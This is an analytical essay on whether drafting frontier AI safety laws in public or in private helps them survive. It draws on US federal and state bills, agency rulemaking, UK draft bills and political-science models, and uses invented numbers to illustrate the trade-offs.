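# Drafting frontier AI safety rules in public: does it help or hurt their survival?

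## Public drafts, private drafts and what it means for a rule to survive

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and regulations that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many define those models by the computing power used to train them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois, which are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress is still drafting federal rules.

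A legislator's office that has just drafted a frontier AI safety rule usually knows that parts of it are wrong. It can publish the draft now and let outsiders find the faults, though opponents will read it too. Or it can show the draft to a few people first (a committee chair, an agency, perhaps the companies it would bind) and publish once they have settled the main points. Some drafters try a middle course called staged disclosure, in which they release the rule in planned steps, from questions to an outline to successive drafts.

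In the autumn of 2026, two groups in Congress handled this choice differently. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a frontier safety bill before releasing any bill text. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. They had published nothing by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The public learned the terms from Reuters, whose four sources included two Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations. So a private draft often has some readers outside government before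 the public sees it.

### What the rules require, and why first drafts go wrong

The contents of these rules have become fairly standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, found four recurring duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks identified. Most of the nine also require developers to report serious incidents.

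The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, shows how detailed such rules can be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require a large developer to post a framework covering its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its internal governance and the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. It would also have to retain a licensed outside auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

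Powers to stop a model are rarer and more contested. The newer state bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit the full-shutdown duty from SB 1047, the California bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. At the federal level, the idea of stopping a model has returned as the Senate negotiators' power to block a release and as an emergency authority in the Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline.

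Even agreed duties can be hard to write down. One difficulty is setting the threshold that decides which models a law covers. The three state laws set it at 10^26 computational operations in training, while the EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties from 10^25. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two, so the lower threshold covers about eighteen models instead of three. Another difficulty is deciding which kinds of model to name. An earlier version of New York's bill singled out distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, probably in response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That version might not have covered a small, dangerous model built with another technique, and the final text drops the reference to distilled models.

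Failures in audit clauses are harder to notice. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that wording this vague cannot guarantee a working audit system, particularly when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. In that case, auditors would compete to be the least demanding.

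A clause can also look strict but bind nobody. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal whose main provision is a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI cannot block deployment, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may deploy anyway. The requirement therefore depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

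### How a text becomes public

Some proposals, such as the Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer bill, first appear as an outline. An outline commits its drafters to a direction but leaves the operative words open. This makes it hard to attack in detail or to correct, since nearly all the faults just described lie in those words. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint about the many statements of principle on frontier AI, saying that principles alone "seldom make for useful legislative text."

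A discussion draft is full bill text that its sponsors publish for comment before they formally introduce it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte gave that as the purpose of the June draft in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is labeled "discussion draft" at the top and has blanks for the bill number and statement of purpose. Its sponsors can still change any of it or drop most of it. In July they introduced legislation covering one part, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported; that bill is the FRONTIER Act.

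When a bill is introduced, it gets a number and goes to a committee. Legislators still often amend it, but the sponsors now have a formal position to defend, and any retreat from it is visible.

A leak can make a draft public at any of these points. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) discusses the episode in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Any office that drafts privately runs some risk that its draft will become public without a covering note asking for comments.

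The sponsors of a bill don't have to read or answer the comments they receive, but a federal agency writing a rule under a statute must follow the Administrative Procedure Act. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the usual process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, typically allows at least 30 days for comments, reviews them, and then publishes the final rule with its responses and a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. It must respond to "significant" comments (Congressional Research Service, 2021). An agency that wants public input before it writes a proposed rule can ask for it in an advance notice.

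Courts enforce this sequence. They ask whether the agency gave the public an adequate opportunity to comment, and the length of the comment period is only one factor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (2012). Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, adds that judges have read into the statute requirements that the proposal adequately foreshadow the final rule and that the agency answer every well-supported criticism.

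Because of these requirements, an agency that rewrites its proposed rule from top to bottom risks losing the rule in court, since the public never had notice of the new version. A legislator can rewrite a published discussion draft just as heavily at no legal risk. Agencies therefore have good reason to settle the large questions privately before they publish anything, and Pierce reports that they do. As a result, the public comment period may begin after the main decisions have been made.

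The Act also lets agencies skip notice and comment for guidance documents, for military and foreign affairs functions, and where the procedure would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. Some government texts never enter the process. In 2026 the White House shared high-level details of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models with a handful of technology companies and withheld the specifics from the public. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain the framework.

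A frontier AI law may well be drafted partly in private and partly in public. The Great American AI Act would leave much of its audit system to CAISI, including the licensing of auditors and the minimum content of an audit. Congress could write such a statute entirely in private, but the agency would then normally have to publish the details for public comment.

### Four senses of survival

People who argue that publication helps or hurts a rule's survival are often talking about different things. At least four need separating.

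Enactment survival means that a proposal becomes law. SB 1047 did not become law, but SB 53, a lighter California bill by the same senator, did in September 2025.

Content survival is how much of a rule's substance remains in the final text. New York's RAISE Act became law, but according to CSIS, the signed version lacks the initial bill's third-party audits and whistleblower protections. The measure depends heavily on which draft is compared with the final text. SB 53 had no audit duty at first, gained one in July 2025, and lost it before passage. The bill therefore lost this major provision relative to the July draft, but not relative to the original.

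A rule survives legally if it withstands challenge in court. Courts may vacate an agency rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or was adopted without a required procedure. Statutes face fewer procedural tests, but courts can also block them. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California statute banning the sale of certain pig meat.

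A rule is durable if it stays in force without being repealed, delayed or weakened. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic bias and later replaced it, without court intervention, with one that Bullock calls less onerous and more business-friendly. Congress can similarly overturn a federal rule by a joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, or leave the rule standing and forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing it.

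Preemption, the displacement of state law by a federal law on the same subject, threatens state rules in both of the last two senses. If the federal law already exists, a court may strike down the state rule, as in the meat case. If Congress passes the federal law later, a state rule that was valid when enacted stops having effect. The Great American AI Act would preempt state rules in this second way. For three years, it would bar states from establishing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but it would leave in place laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after deployment. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be the most likely to lose effect.

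It is hard to say how much else would be preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that governs how companies offer a product to the public, but that they can meet only by changing how they train the model. It is unclear whether such a law regulates deployment or development. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so there is no firm precedent. He expects judges to focus on what a state law does and give little weight to how it is described, because the Supreme Court reasoned that way about the meat ban, which the Court said "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." The federal proposals of 2026 also differ. The draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws, while Jacobs describes her bill as a floor that states may build on.

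None of the four senses measures whether a rule is good. CSIS regards whistleblower protection as cheap and highly effective, but New York dropped it. California's SB 53 is in force, yet Bullock observes that the developer xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. He still thinks the law's light touch is a virtue on the whole. He worries about the Great American AI Act partly because Congress passes so little on AI that an inadequate 2026 framework could stay in place indefinitely.

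### An invented trade-off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier safety bill drafted in private has a 30% chance of enactment and would keep 90% of its original content if enacted. Suppose also that publishing the draft early would broaden support and raise the chance to 50%, but would make the bargaining harder, so that the enacted text would keep only 60%. Multiplying the chance of enactment by the share kept gives the expected share of the original content that becomes law, which is 27% for the private draft and 30% for the public one.

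The lead is thin, and any of several small changes reverses it.

| Assumption | Private draft | Public draft |
|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.300 |
| Publicity rouses more opponents than expected | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 | 0.44 × 0.60 = 0.264 |
| The public bill loses a few more clauses | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 | 0.50 × 0.53 = 0.265 |
| Private talks win over one more committee member | 0.34 × 0.90 = 0.306 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.300 |

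No office can estimate its chances in Congress to within six points, so the arithmetic cannot settle whether to publish. But it does show that publication is the better choice when it raises the chance of enactment by a larger factor than it shrinks the content. In the first row, the chance rises by a factor of 1.67, from 30% to 50%, and the content shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 90% to 60%. An argument that publication removes some of a bill's clauses, or wins it some supporters, is therefore incomplete unless it compares the two effects.

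The product also leaves out what happens after enactment. If the public law had an 80% chance of surviving five years of lawsuits and elections, and the private one 60%, the scores would become 0.24 and 0.16. If those chances were reversed, the private draft would lead by 0.22 to 0.18.

The score weights all content equally, so losing the power to stop a release may count for no more than losing a study of the labor market. A failed bill scores zero, even though other legislatures borrow from failed bills. For example, an early version of the RAISE Act used much the same compute and cost threshold as SB 1047, which had already failed. The score also cannot fall below zero, so it cannot reflect net harm. Bullock judges that the Great American AI Act contains the best federal framework yet proposed, but that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good because of the state laws it would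 displace.

The most serious omission is that the 90% and 60% figures don't distinguish corrections from concessions. They measure how closely a rule keeps to its first draft, so both kinds of change lower the score. New York's legislators probably corrected a mistake when they removed the reference to distilled models from their bill, but the change slightly lowered the bill's score.

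## The case for publishing early

Sponsors who publish early usually say they want corrections. In September 2023 Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, outlined his plans in an "intent bill," which legislators use to draw comments. The bill could not advance that year. He said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (Senator Scott Wiener's office) that the surest way to get comments on an idea "is to put legislative text in print." By the following May the full bill was under attack online. Wiener defended his approach in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), writing that he had published the outline "in order to transparently gather feedback" and that more than three months remained for amendments.

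Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan gave similar reasons for releasing the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Obernolte hoped that comments would "strengthen the legislation," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said, "Come tell us where the language fails," and called the draft an "opening bid, not a final answer." Bullock opposes the draft as written but agrees that the point of a discussion draft is "to bring potential issues like these to ..."

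These statements rest on an argument with five premises:

1. Knowledge of how a rule will fail lies with many people outside the drafting office.
2. Those people can find errors only in actual text.
3. Errors are cheaper to fix before the sponsors have committed themselves.
4. People who have had a hearing oppose a bill less.
5. Supporters cannot organize around a text they have not seen.

If all five hold, early publication improves a rule and also makes it likelier to pass.

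### Finding the errors

Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal agency rules from 2009 to 2012, takes the idea of dispersed knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (Sunstein, 2013), he describes the office as collecting and combining information that outsiders supply mainly through public comments, which he had not expected before he took the job. In a lecture published by The Regulatory Review (2013), he said that rulemaking depends "critically, or even urgently" on what people outside government know. Some of what they know is simply that the wording is unclear, which the officials in one case knew their subject too well to notice. A commenter told them, "You think it's clear. We have no idea what these words mean," as Sunstein recalled in *Cass Sunstein on what law professors don't get about government*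 (Center for Regulatory Effectiveness).

A sponsor could gather much of this privately, but only from people it thinks to consult. Sunstein's office relied on other federal departments, which knew how a rule would affect farmers or the energy supply. Wiener consulted experts in industry and academia before he released even the outline, but he later heard from startups, academics and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to modify) that his bill might burden the small developers he meant to exempt. By May 2024 he was considering new definitions of "covered model" and "derivative model." He presented these as drafting problems, although a sponsor under attack has some reason to describe a concession that way.

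The timing of those complaints bears on whether outsiders need to see actual text. By then, Wiener's outline had been public for eight months and the bill for about three. When his office announced the outline, it described a trigger based on computing power but gave no figure, so a small developer could not tell whether it would be covered. That may be why the complaints came late. Or few people may have read either document, since Wiener dates the surge of online criticism to the few weeks before his letter.

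Bullock's reading of the Great American AI Act is cleaner evidence for publishing early. He found that the draft's whistleblower clause protects only employees who report a violation of federal law. State laws already cover reports of lawbreaking, and an employee who warned the government about a serious danger arising from legal work would get no protection. An outline promising "whistleblower protections" would probably have satisfied most readers. Bullock found a similar gap in the audit provisions. The government could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but the draft leaves unclear what happens if the auditor finds the developer's safeguards inadequate. Bullock published these criticisms about a month after the draft appeared, and he reports that Trahan's office has signaled it may fix both problems.

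Mistakes in a published draft can do harm even before the rules are final. Sunstein points out that a proposed rule can change people's behavior if they expect the final version to look the same, which is one reason his office tried to catch serious errors before publication. A developer that expected a badly drawn threshold to become law might plan its next model around it. The risk is smaller for a discussion draft, because its sponsors have announced that they expect to change it, but it grows as the draft begins to look final.

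### Fixing them before the sponsors dig in

British governments sometimes publish a bill in draft so that a parliamentary committee can examine it before formal introduction. A House of Lords committee recommended making this the norm in 2004, as the committee recalled in *The Legislative Process* (UK Parliament), but draft bills are still the exception. In *Building Legislative Capacity*, Caygill (2024) counted 128 of them between 1997 and 2022, a period in which Parliament passed 876 acts.

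Ministers can accept changes more easily while a bill is still a draft, partly because of pride. Westminster treats steering a bill through largely unamended as a mark of political competence, Caygill notes, so ministers find it hard to accept changes once they have introduced a bill. Late changes also take more work. Sargeant and Pannell (2022), in *The legislative process*, explain that each amendment to an introduced bill needs fresh political approval, analysis and drafting. They cite the 2015 draft bill on the surveillance powers of the police and intelligence agencies, which followed an earlier attempt that the government had withdrawn. Three committees examined the new draft, the government adopted the vast majority of 198 proposed amendments, and the bill passed despite being technical and controversial.

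But the government had time for that much scrutiny only because it was under little pressure to pass the bill quickly. From 2007 on, committees took an average of 133 days to report on a draft, by Sargeant and Pannell's count. The draft Civil Law Reform Bill came out in December 2009. The committee reported just after the government had lost the May 2010 election, and nobody ever introduced the bill. Publishing a draft also doesn't oblige anyone to listen. Ministers introduced a civil aviation bill two days after the committee's report on the draft and never responded to the report.

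The British record probably also makes early publication look better than it is, because governments choose which bills to publish in draft. Caygill reports that only three of the draft bills published between 2010 and 2022 went no further and that two more failed after introduction, which is a high rate of survival. But governments rarely publish their most important manifesto bills in draft, and a government with a majority can pass most of what it introduces, a power that two members of the US House of Representatives don't have.

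Sponsors may also have committed themselves before they publish. The Great American AI Act came out of months of negotiation between a Republican who wanted preemption of state laws and a Democrat who wanted strong federal duties. Trahan told Hendrix that the limits on preemption were "non-negotiable." Sargeant and Pannell observed that ministers in coalition governments similarly hesitate to offer concessions that would reopen a bargain with their partners. Early publication should therefore do most for clauses outside the sponsors' bargain. The whistleblower and audit gaps may well fall outside it, but the scope of preemption, which Bullock considers the draft's worst fault, is at its center.

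### Whether critics report what they find

This argument assumes that people who find an error will report it. Supporters of the bill have good reason to do so, but opponents may prefer to wait and raise it at a committee hearing, where it will do more damage.

An opponent of a bill gains by reporting an error in it when the error would increase the opponent's loss by a larger proportion than the correction would increase the bill's chance of passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 10 if the corrected bill became law and 12 if the bill passed with the error. The bill has a 40% chance of passing with the error and a 45% chance without it, because the correction would win over a few legislators. The company's expected loss is 0.40 × 12 = 4.8 if it keeps quiet and 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 if it reports the error, so it reports. If the error would add only 1 to the company's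 loss, the expected loss from keeping quiet would be 0.40 × 11 = 4.4, so it would keep quiet.

Some errors also save companies money. A developer has no financial reason to point out that an audit clause lacks a penalty. Industry comments should therefore be more useful for finding clauses that are clumsy or too strict than for finding those that are too weak. Somebody else has to find the weak clauses, as Bullock did. The best reply to the worry that critics will stay silent about errors is that they gain nothing by hiding one that a supporter is about to report. This holds only if the bill has supporters with the time and expertise to read it closely (the discussion draft was 269 pages long).

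Publication also brings in comments that are wrong. Wiener had to answer claims that his bill threatened developers with prison for the models they built, when its only criminal penalty was for perjury. A sponsor can correct such claims more easily early on, but doing so takes time away from fixing errors in the draft.

### Opponents and supporters

British governments hope that publishing a draft will build goodwill, and several people whom Sargeant and Pannell interviewed thought it did ease a bill's passage. But being heard probably doesn't win people over by itself, since in the surveillance case the government also adopted most of what the committees asked for. Similarly, Bullock expects that most of the AI safety community, along with groups such as child safety advocates, would support the Great American AI Act or turn neutral if its sponsors made clear that it displaced only the frontier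 safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. They would be responding to a change in the text. The premise that publishing a draft builds goodwill is much more plausible if it means that people oppose a bill less when they get what they asked for, but then the sponsor may be giving up some of the bill's content to reduce opposition.

Sponsors can also hear people's views in private. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, a federal appeals court reasoned that informal contacts with industry and others may help an agency "win needed support for its program." Richard Murphy quotes the passage in a *Wake Forest Law Review* essay and suggests that it is much like what the US Chamber of Commerce would say.

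Some opponents object to a bill so fundamentally that no amendment would satisfy them. The White House had been skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft did too little and said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." The British government's House of Lords Reform Bill shows how little early scrutiny can do about opposition this deep. A committee had examined the bill in draft, but ministers withdrew it when their own backbenchers would not agree to a timetable for debate.

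A published text can help a sponsor distinguish opponents who reject the whole bill from those who want a clause changed. In August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener replied that OpenAI had criticized no specific provision and had argued for federal action instead. That reply would carry little weight if the company had never seen the provisions. It may persuade an undecided legislator but is unlikely to change the opponent's mind.

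Trahan said she wanted "a coalition before we file it," so potential allies need something to read. Murphy offers a reason to think allies need publication more than opponents do. When he asked John Walke, a clean-air lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which single change would most help his work, Walke asked for prompt, searchable disclosure of what outsiders tell an agency before it proposes a rule. Companies facing regulation tend to be in regular contact with the agency, while public-interest groups often learn of a plan only from the published proposal.

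Publishing a draft also informs opponents, and British ministers worry that lengthy scrutiny of a controversial one gives campaigners time to mobilize. Hendrix lists two technology trade associations among the early supporters of the Great American AI Act, but the labor federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge quickly attacked its preemption clause. Trahan had hoped to win some of these groups over. Whether their early opposition helps or hurts her depends on whether she can change that clause.

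### The fishbowl

Another argument for publishing early is accountability, which does not depend on catching errors. In an essay in Democracy's *Regulating the Digital Economy*, Sunstein distinguishes two arguments for public comment: it gathers information, and it makes unelected officials more accountable. He thinks the first matters more, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once urgently needed the accountability.

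In 1983 William Ruckelshaus took over the EPA after his predecessor, Anne Burford, had lost the confidence of Congress. He promised the Senate that the agency would operate "in a fishbowl," and explained how in a memo to all employees, reproduced in EPA's *Ruckelshaus Takes Steps to Improve Flow of Agency Information* (1983). Staff were to take "affirmative steps to seek out the views" of people whom a decision would affect. Senior officials had to release their appointment calendars every week. Anyone who learned significant new facts in a meeting about a rule had to put a written summary in the public file, so that, as far as practicable, the agency did not base decisions on information the public had never seen. Ruckelshaus put the memo into force at once and gave the public 30 days to comment on it.

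He still held this view in 2017, when he argued in *Pruitt is turning his back on transparency at the EPA* (Bangor Daily News, 2017) that people must be able to believe the agency when it tells them that water is safe to drink. Under a secretive administrator, he wrote, "even innocent actions create an air of suspicion." The argument fits frontier AI rules fairly well, since the public cannot check for itself whether a model is safe. But the evidence is a former official's judgment of his own policy. The policy has at least lasted. Zeldin (2026) reaffirmed its principles in March 2026 in *Message to EPA Employees from Administrator Zeldin*.

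The memo required less openness than its nickname suggests. Ruckelshaus considered tighter limits on outside contacts but rejected them because they would inhibit "the free flow of information and views." Staff could still meet one interest group without inviting the others. The duty to file written comments covered those that arrived during or after the comment period, and Murphy finds that a later version of the memo also appears to leave out the period before a proposal. The memo supports the principle behind early publication, but it is not an example of the practice because it did not require the EPA to publish unfinished rules.

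Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. That may be true, but it concerns who writes a bill, not whether they write it in public. They did their own bipartisan writing in private.

### What should follow if the view is right

If publishing a draft early improves it, we would expect the most useful corrections to concern particular clauses and to come from people the sponsors had not consulted. We would also expect sponsors to adopt many of these corrections before introducing the bill. The whistleblower and audit clauses of the Great American AI Act are a fair test of this. The revised rule should also work at least as well as the original. If the changes in the next version mostly remove duties, the sponsors have probably been making concessions.

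Groups with a specific complaint should also go quiet or endorse the bill once its sponsors have addressed that complaint, leaving mainly opponents who reject the whole approach. Bills drafted in private should meet the same objections after introduction, when their sponsors find it harder to make concessions. If comparable bills drafted in private never meet those objections, or meet much weaker ones, early publication is creating opponents as well as informing them.

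## The case for drafting in private

Sponsors who draft in private worry that publishing an early draft will make enemies that a finished bill would not. Publication gives opponents exact wording to attack and months to attack it. Companies that would pay for the rule organize faster than the public that would benefit. People keep judging a bill by its worst clause even after the sponsors delete that clause. Sponsors also find it hard to make concessions in front of their own supporters. Those who draft in private accept that first drafts contain mistakes, but they think a few well-chosen readers can catch the worst of them.

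For two centuries, congressional committees generally drafted legislation behind closed doors, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Reforms in the 1970s opened those meetings and put many more votes on the record. D'Angelo and Ranalli argue that the reforms backfired, because corporations and special interests watch Congress far more closely than the public does.

### A target, and time to attack it

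In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes tend to out-organize large groups with small ones. Someone who works for a public benefit spends their own time and money, gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and would get that share anyway if others did the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and would be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. Each company would still have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would read a long bill to gain $5.

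The political scientist Frances Lee told a House committee in *Congressional Transparency* (2019) that openness has worked much as Olson would predict. Interest groups follow negotiations in real time, get their supporters to call and email congressional offices, and run or threaten advertising campaigns. Ordinary citizens cannot match them. Some lobbyists damage a bill without opposing it. A staffer who helped negotiate a 2015 Medicare law described "15,000 lobbyists who want to be involved," many of them hoping to add their own provisions. The staff credited secrecy with keeping those provisions out.

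Thomas McGarity of the University of Texas School of Law described the same kind of fight over agency rules in *Administrative Law as Blood Sport* (2012). He argued that when the stakes are high enough, companies not only file comments but also run publicity campaigns, attack officials personally, and press members of Congress to cut an agency's budget or hold up its nominees. His main example was the rules that agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. *Participatory Inequality*, a study of those rules, counts 264,709 public comments across 239 rulemakings and reports that organized interests spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbyists and lawyers.

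McGarity shows how fierce the opposition can be but offers little evidence on whether secrecy would have prevented it. The agencies had to publish their proposals, so he had no private rulemakings to compare them with. Opponents can also use most of these tactics against a finished rule, and companies with this much at stake will often be lobbying before any proposal appears. Publication should therefore matter most for opponents who have no lobbyists, such as small startups and volunteer open-source developers, who may first learn of a bill from its text.

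### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which gave the group's opponents an unusual amount to attack. The group had said on an earlier web page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), that it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the bill. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also from the group, lists the main provisions: a new federal agency, permits, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers.

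In *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. It sorted AI systems into four tiers. Developers would have to test "medium-concern" systems every month. That tier initially began at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the threshold now used in the three state laws. Developers of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model weights, and deployment. In an emergency, the president could seize weights or halt frontier development.

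Critics focused on particular clauses of the model bill. Matt Mittelsteadt attacked the severability clause, under which courts that found part of the law unconstitutional were to amend that part so that it still reduced risk as far as the Constitution allowed. He summarized this as AI being "too scary to follow the constitution." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute singled out a section on oversight by Congress and the courts. Normally, if Congress overturns an agency's rule, the agency cannot reissue one that is substantially the same. Under the model bill, a rule would have counted as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the whole scheme "abjectly unconstitutional."

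Mowshowitz broadly favored the bill and thought much of this criticism was overblown, but he agreed with Chilson about the 20% provision and wanted it removed. A skeptical reader could have raised this objection with the group privately before publication. Defenders of publishing early drafts can reply that the group learned of the objection by publishing.

The attack on the model bill also extended to California's SB 1047. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Chilson presented the two bills as products of the same movement. He described the model bill's raids, seizures and criminal penalties at length, then argued that SB 1047, despite its milder language, could have "a similarly authoritarian effect." Scott Wiener could not fix this by amending SB 1047, because the clauses Chilson described were in the model bill.

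In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe (2024), disputed three of Chilson's claims. Chilson had said that the new agency would govern weather forecasting systems, and Green-Lowe answered that the bill exempted them. On Mowshowitz's reading, their developers could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but still some paperwork. Chilson had also said that open-source projects would have to identify all their users. Green-Lowe replied that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, which doesn't answer the point. His reply was stronger on the agency head's power to shut down the industry, which Chilson had said could last six months. Green-Lowe noted that it would lapse after two months without the president's approval. But his letter was disputing details with readers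 who had already seen the word "authoritarian" in a headline.

The model bill had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson wrote. A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a rewritten version that relied on independent auditors and exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Soon afterwards the group ran out of money and announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down. Publication doesn't explain all of this, since an advocacy group's model bill starts with no votes behind it and most such bills fail. The central idea also survived the attack. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which advanced AI developers would submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval (Reason, 2025).

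The same group did have some success in private. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills, including one that strengthened a safety office and one that protected officials' financial independence. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington norms. As far as an outsider can tell, the edits improved some of the bills, but none passed, which he put down to an unproductive Congress.

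### Bargaining in front of an audience

*Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, compares two assemblies that wrote constitutions: the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors, and the French assembly that began work in 1789 in front of crowded public galleries. In Elster's account, the French deputies spoke to please the galleries, and those who took unpopular positions had reason to fear the crowd. The Americans could change their minds more easily. James Madison later said that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stay consistent. Lee cites both Madison and Alexander Hamilton as believing that secrecy was vital to the agreement.

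Elster did not conclude that secrecy is simply better. People speaking in public have to defend their demands as good for everyone, while people in a closed room can trade favors and threaten to walk out. The private bargains in Philadelphia included protections for slavery. In other work, Elster recommended combining closed committees with open debates in the full assembly. The comparison between Philadelphia and France is also loose, since France was in the middle of a revolution.

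David Stasavage used a formal model in *Polarization and Publicity* (2007) to give a more general reason to expect hardened positions. In the model, a representative bargains for voters who believe that a certain policy is best for them. She may learn that the other side's policy would serve them better, but the voters can't see what she has learned. They also know that some representatives favor the other side's policy whatever its merits. So when they watch her concede, they can't tell whether she changed her mind because of what she learned or favored the other side's policy all along.

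Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voters who want strict AI rules think there is a 70% chance that their representative is loyal, meaning that she shares their aims. They expect a loyal representative to find good grounds for giving up a shutdown power 20% of the time, and a disloyal one to give it up 90% of the time. Out of 100 such representatives, 41 would concede, of whom 14 would be loyal (70 × 0.20) and 27 disloyal (30 × 0.90). If she concedes, the chance that she is loyal therefore falls to 14/41, or 34%. Of the 59 who would refuse, 56 would be loyal, so a refusal raises the chance to 95%.

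A representative who cares enough about reelection will therefore refuse to concede even when she knows she should. Once voters expect every loyal representative to refuse, conceding looks even worse. Representatives on the other side face the same pressure, so both sides repeat what their voters already believe, and the voters learn nothing from the debate and remain as far apart as before. In private talks, voters see only the final deal and cannot tell who gave up what, so representatives can act on what they know. Voters understand this, so the deal gives them some reason to reconsider their views. *Government transparency and policymaking* (2007) presents a related model, in which lawmakers who would choose well in private choose worse in public to look unbiased.

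In Stasavage's argument, privacy also protects a representative who really is betraying her voters. And the model concerns whether voters can see who takes which position, not whether they can see a text. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan bargained for months in private and then published a compromise. The draft showed what they had agreed on, but not who had conceded each clause. Publishing it exposes only the changes they make afterwards, though these matter because dropping a clause is then a visible retreat. The argument therefore supports private talks more strongly than it supports keeping the resulting draft private.

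### Why half a deal is worse than none

Sarah Binder and Frances Lee applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Making Deals in Congress*, a chapter of a 2013 task force report for the American Political Science Association. They argue that the parties to a successful deal tend to trade concessions, each giving up something it cares about less for something it cares about more, and seldom split the difference on one issue. Neither concession is defensible by itself, so the parties have to reveal both at once.

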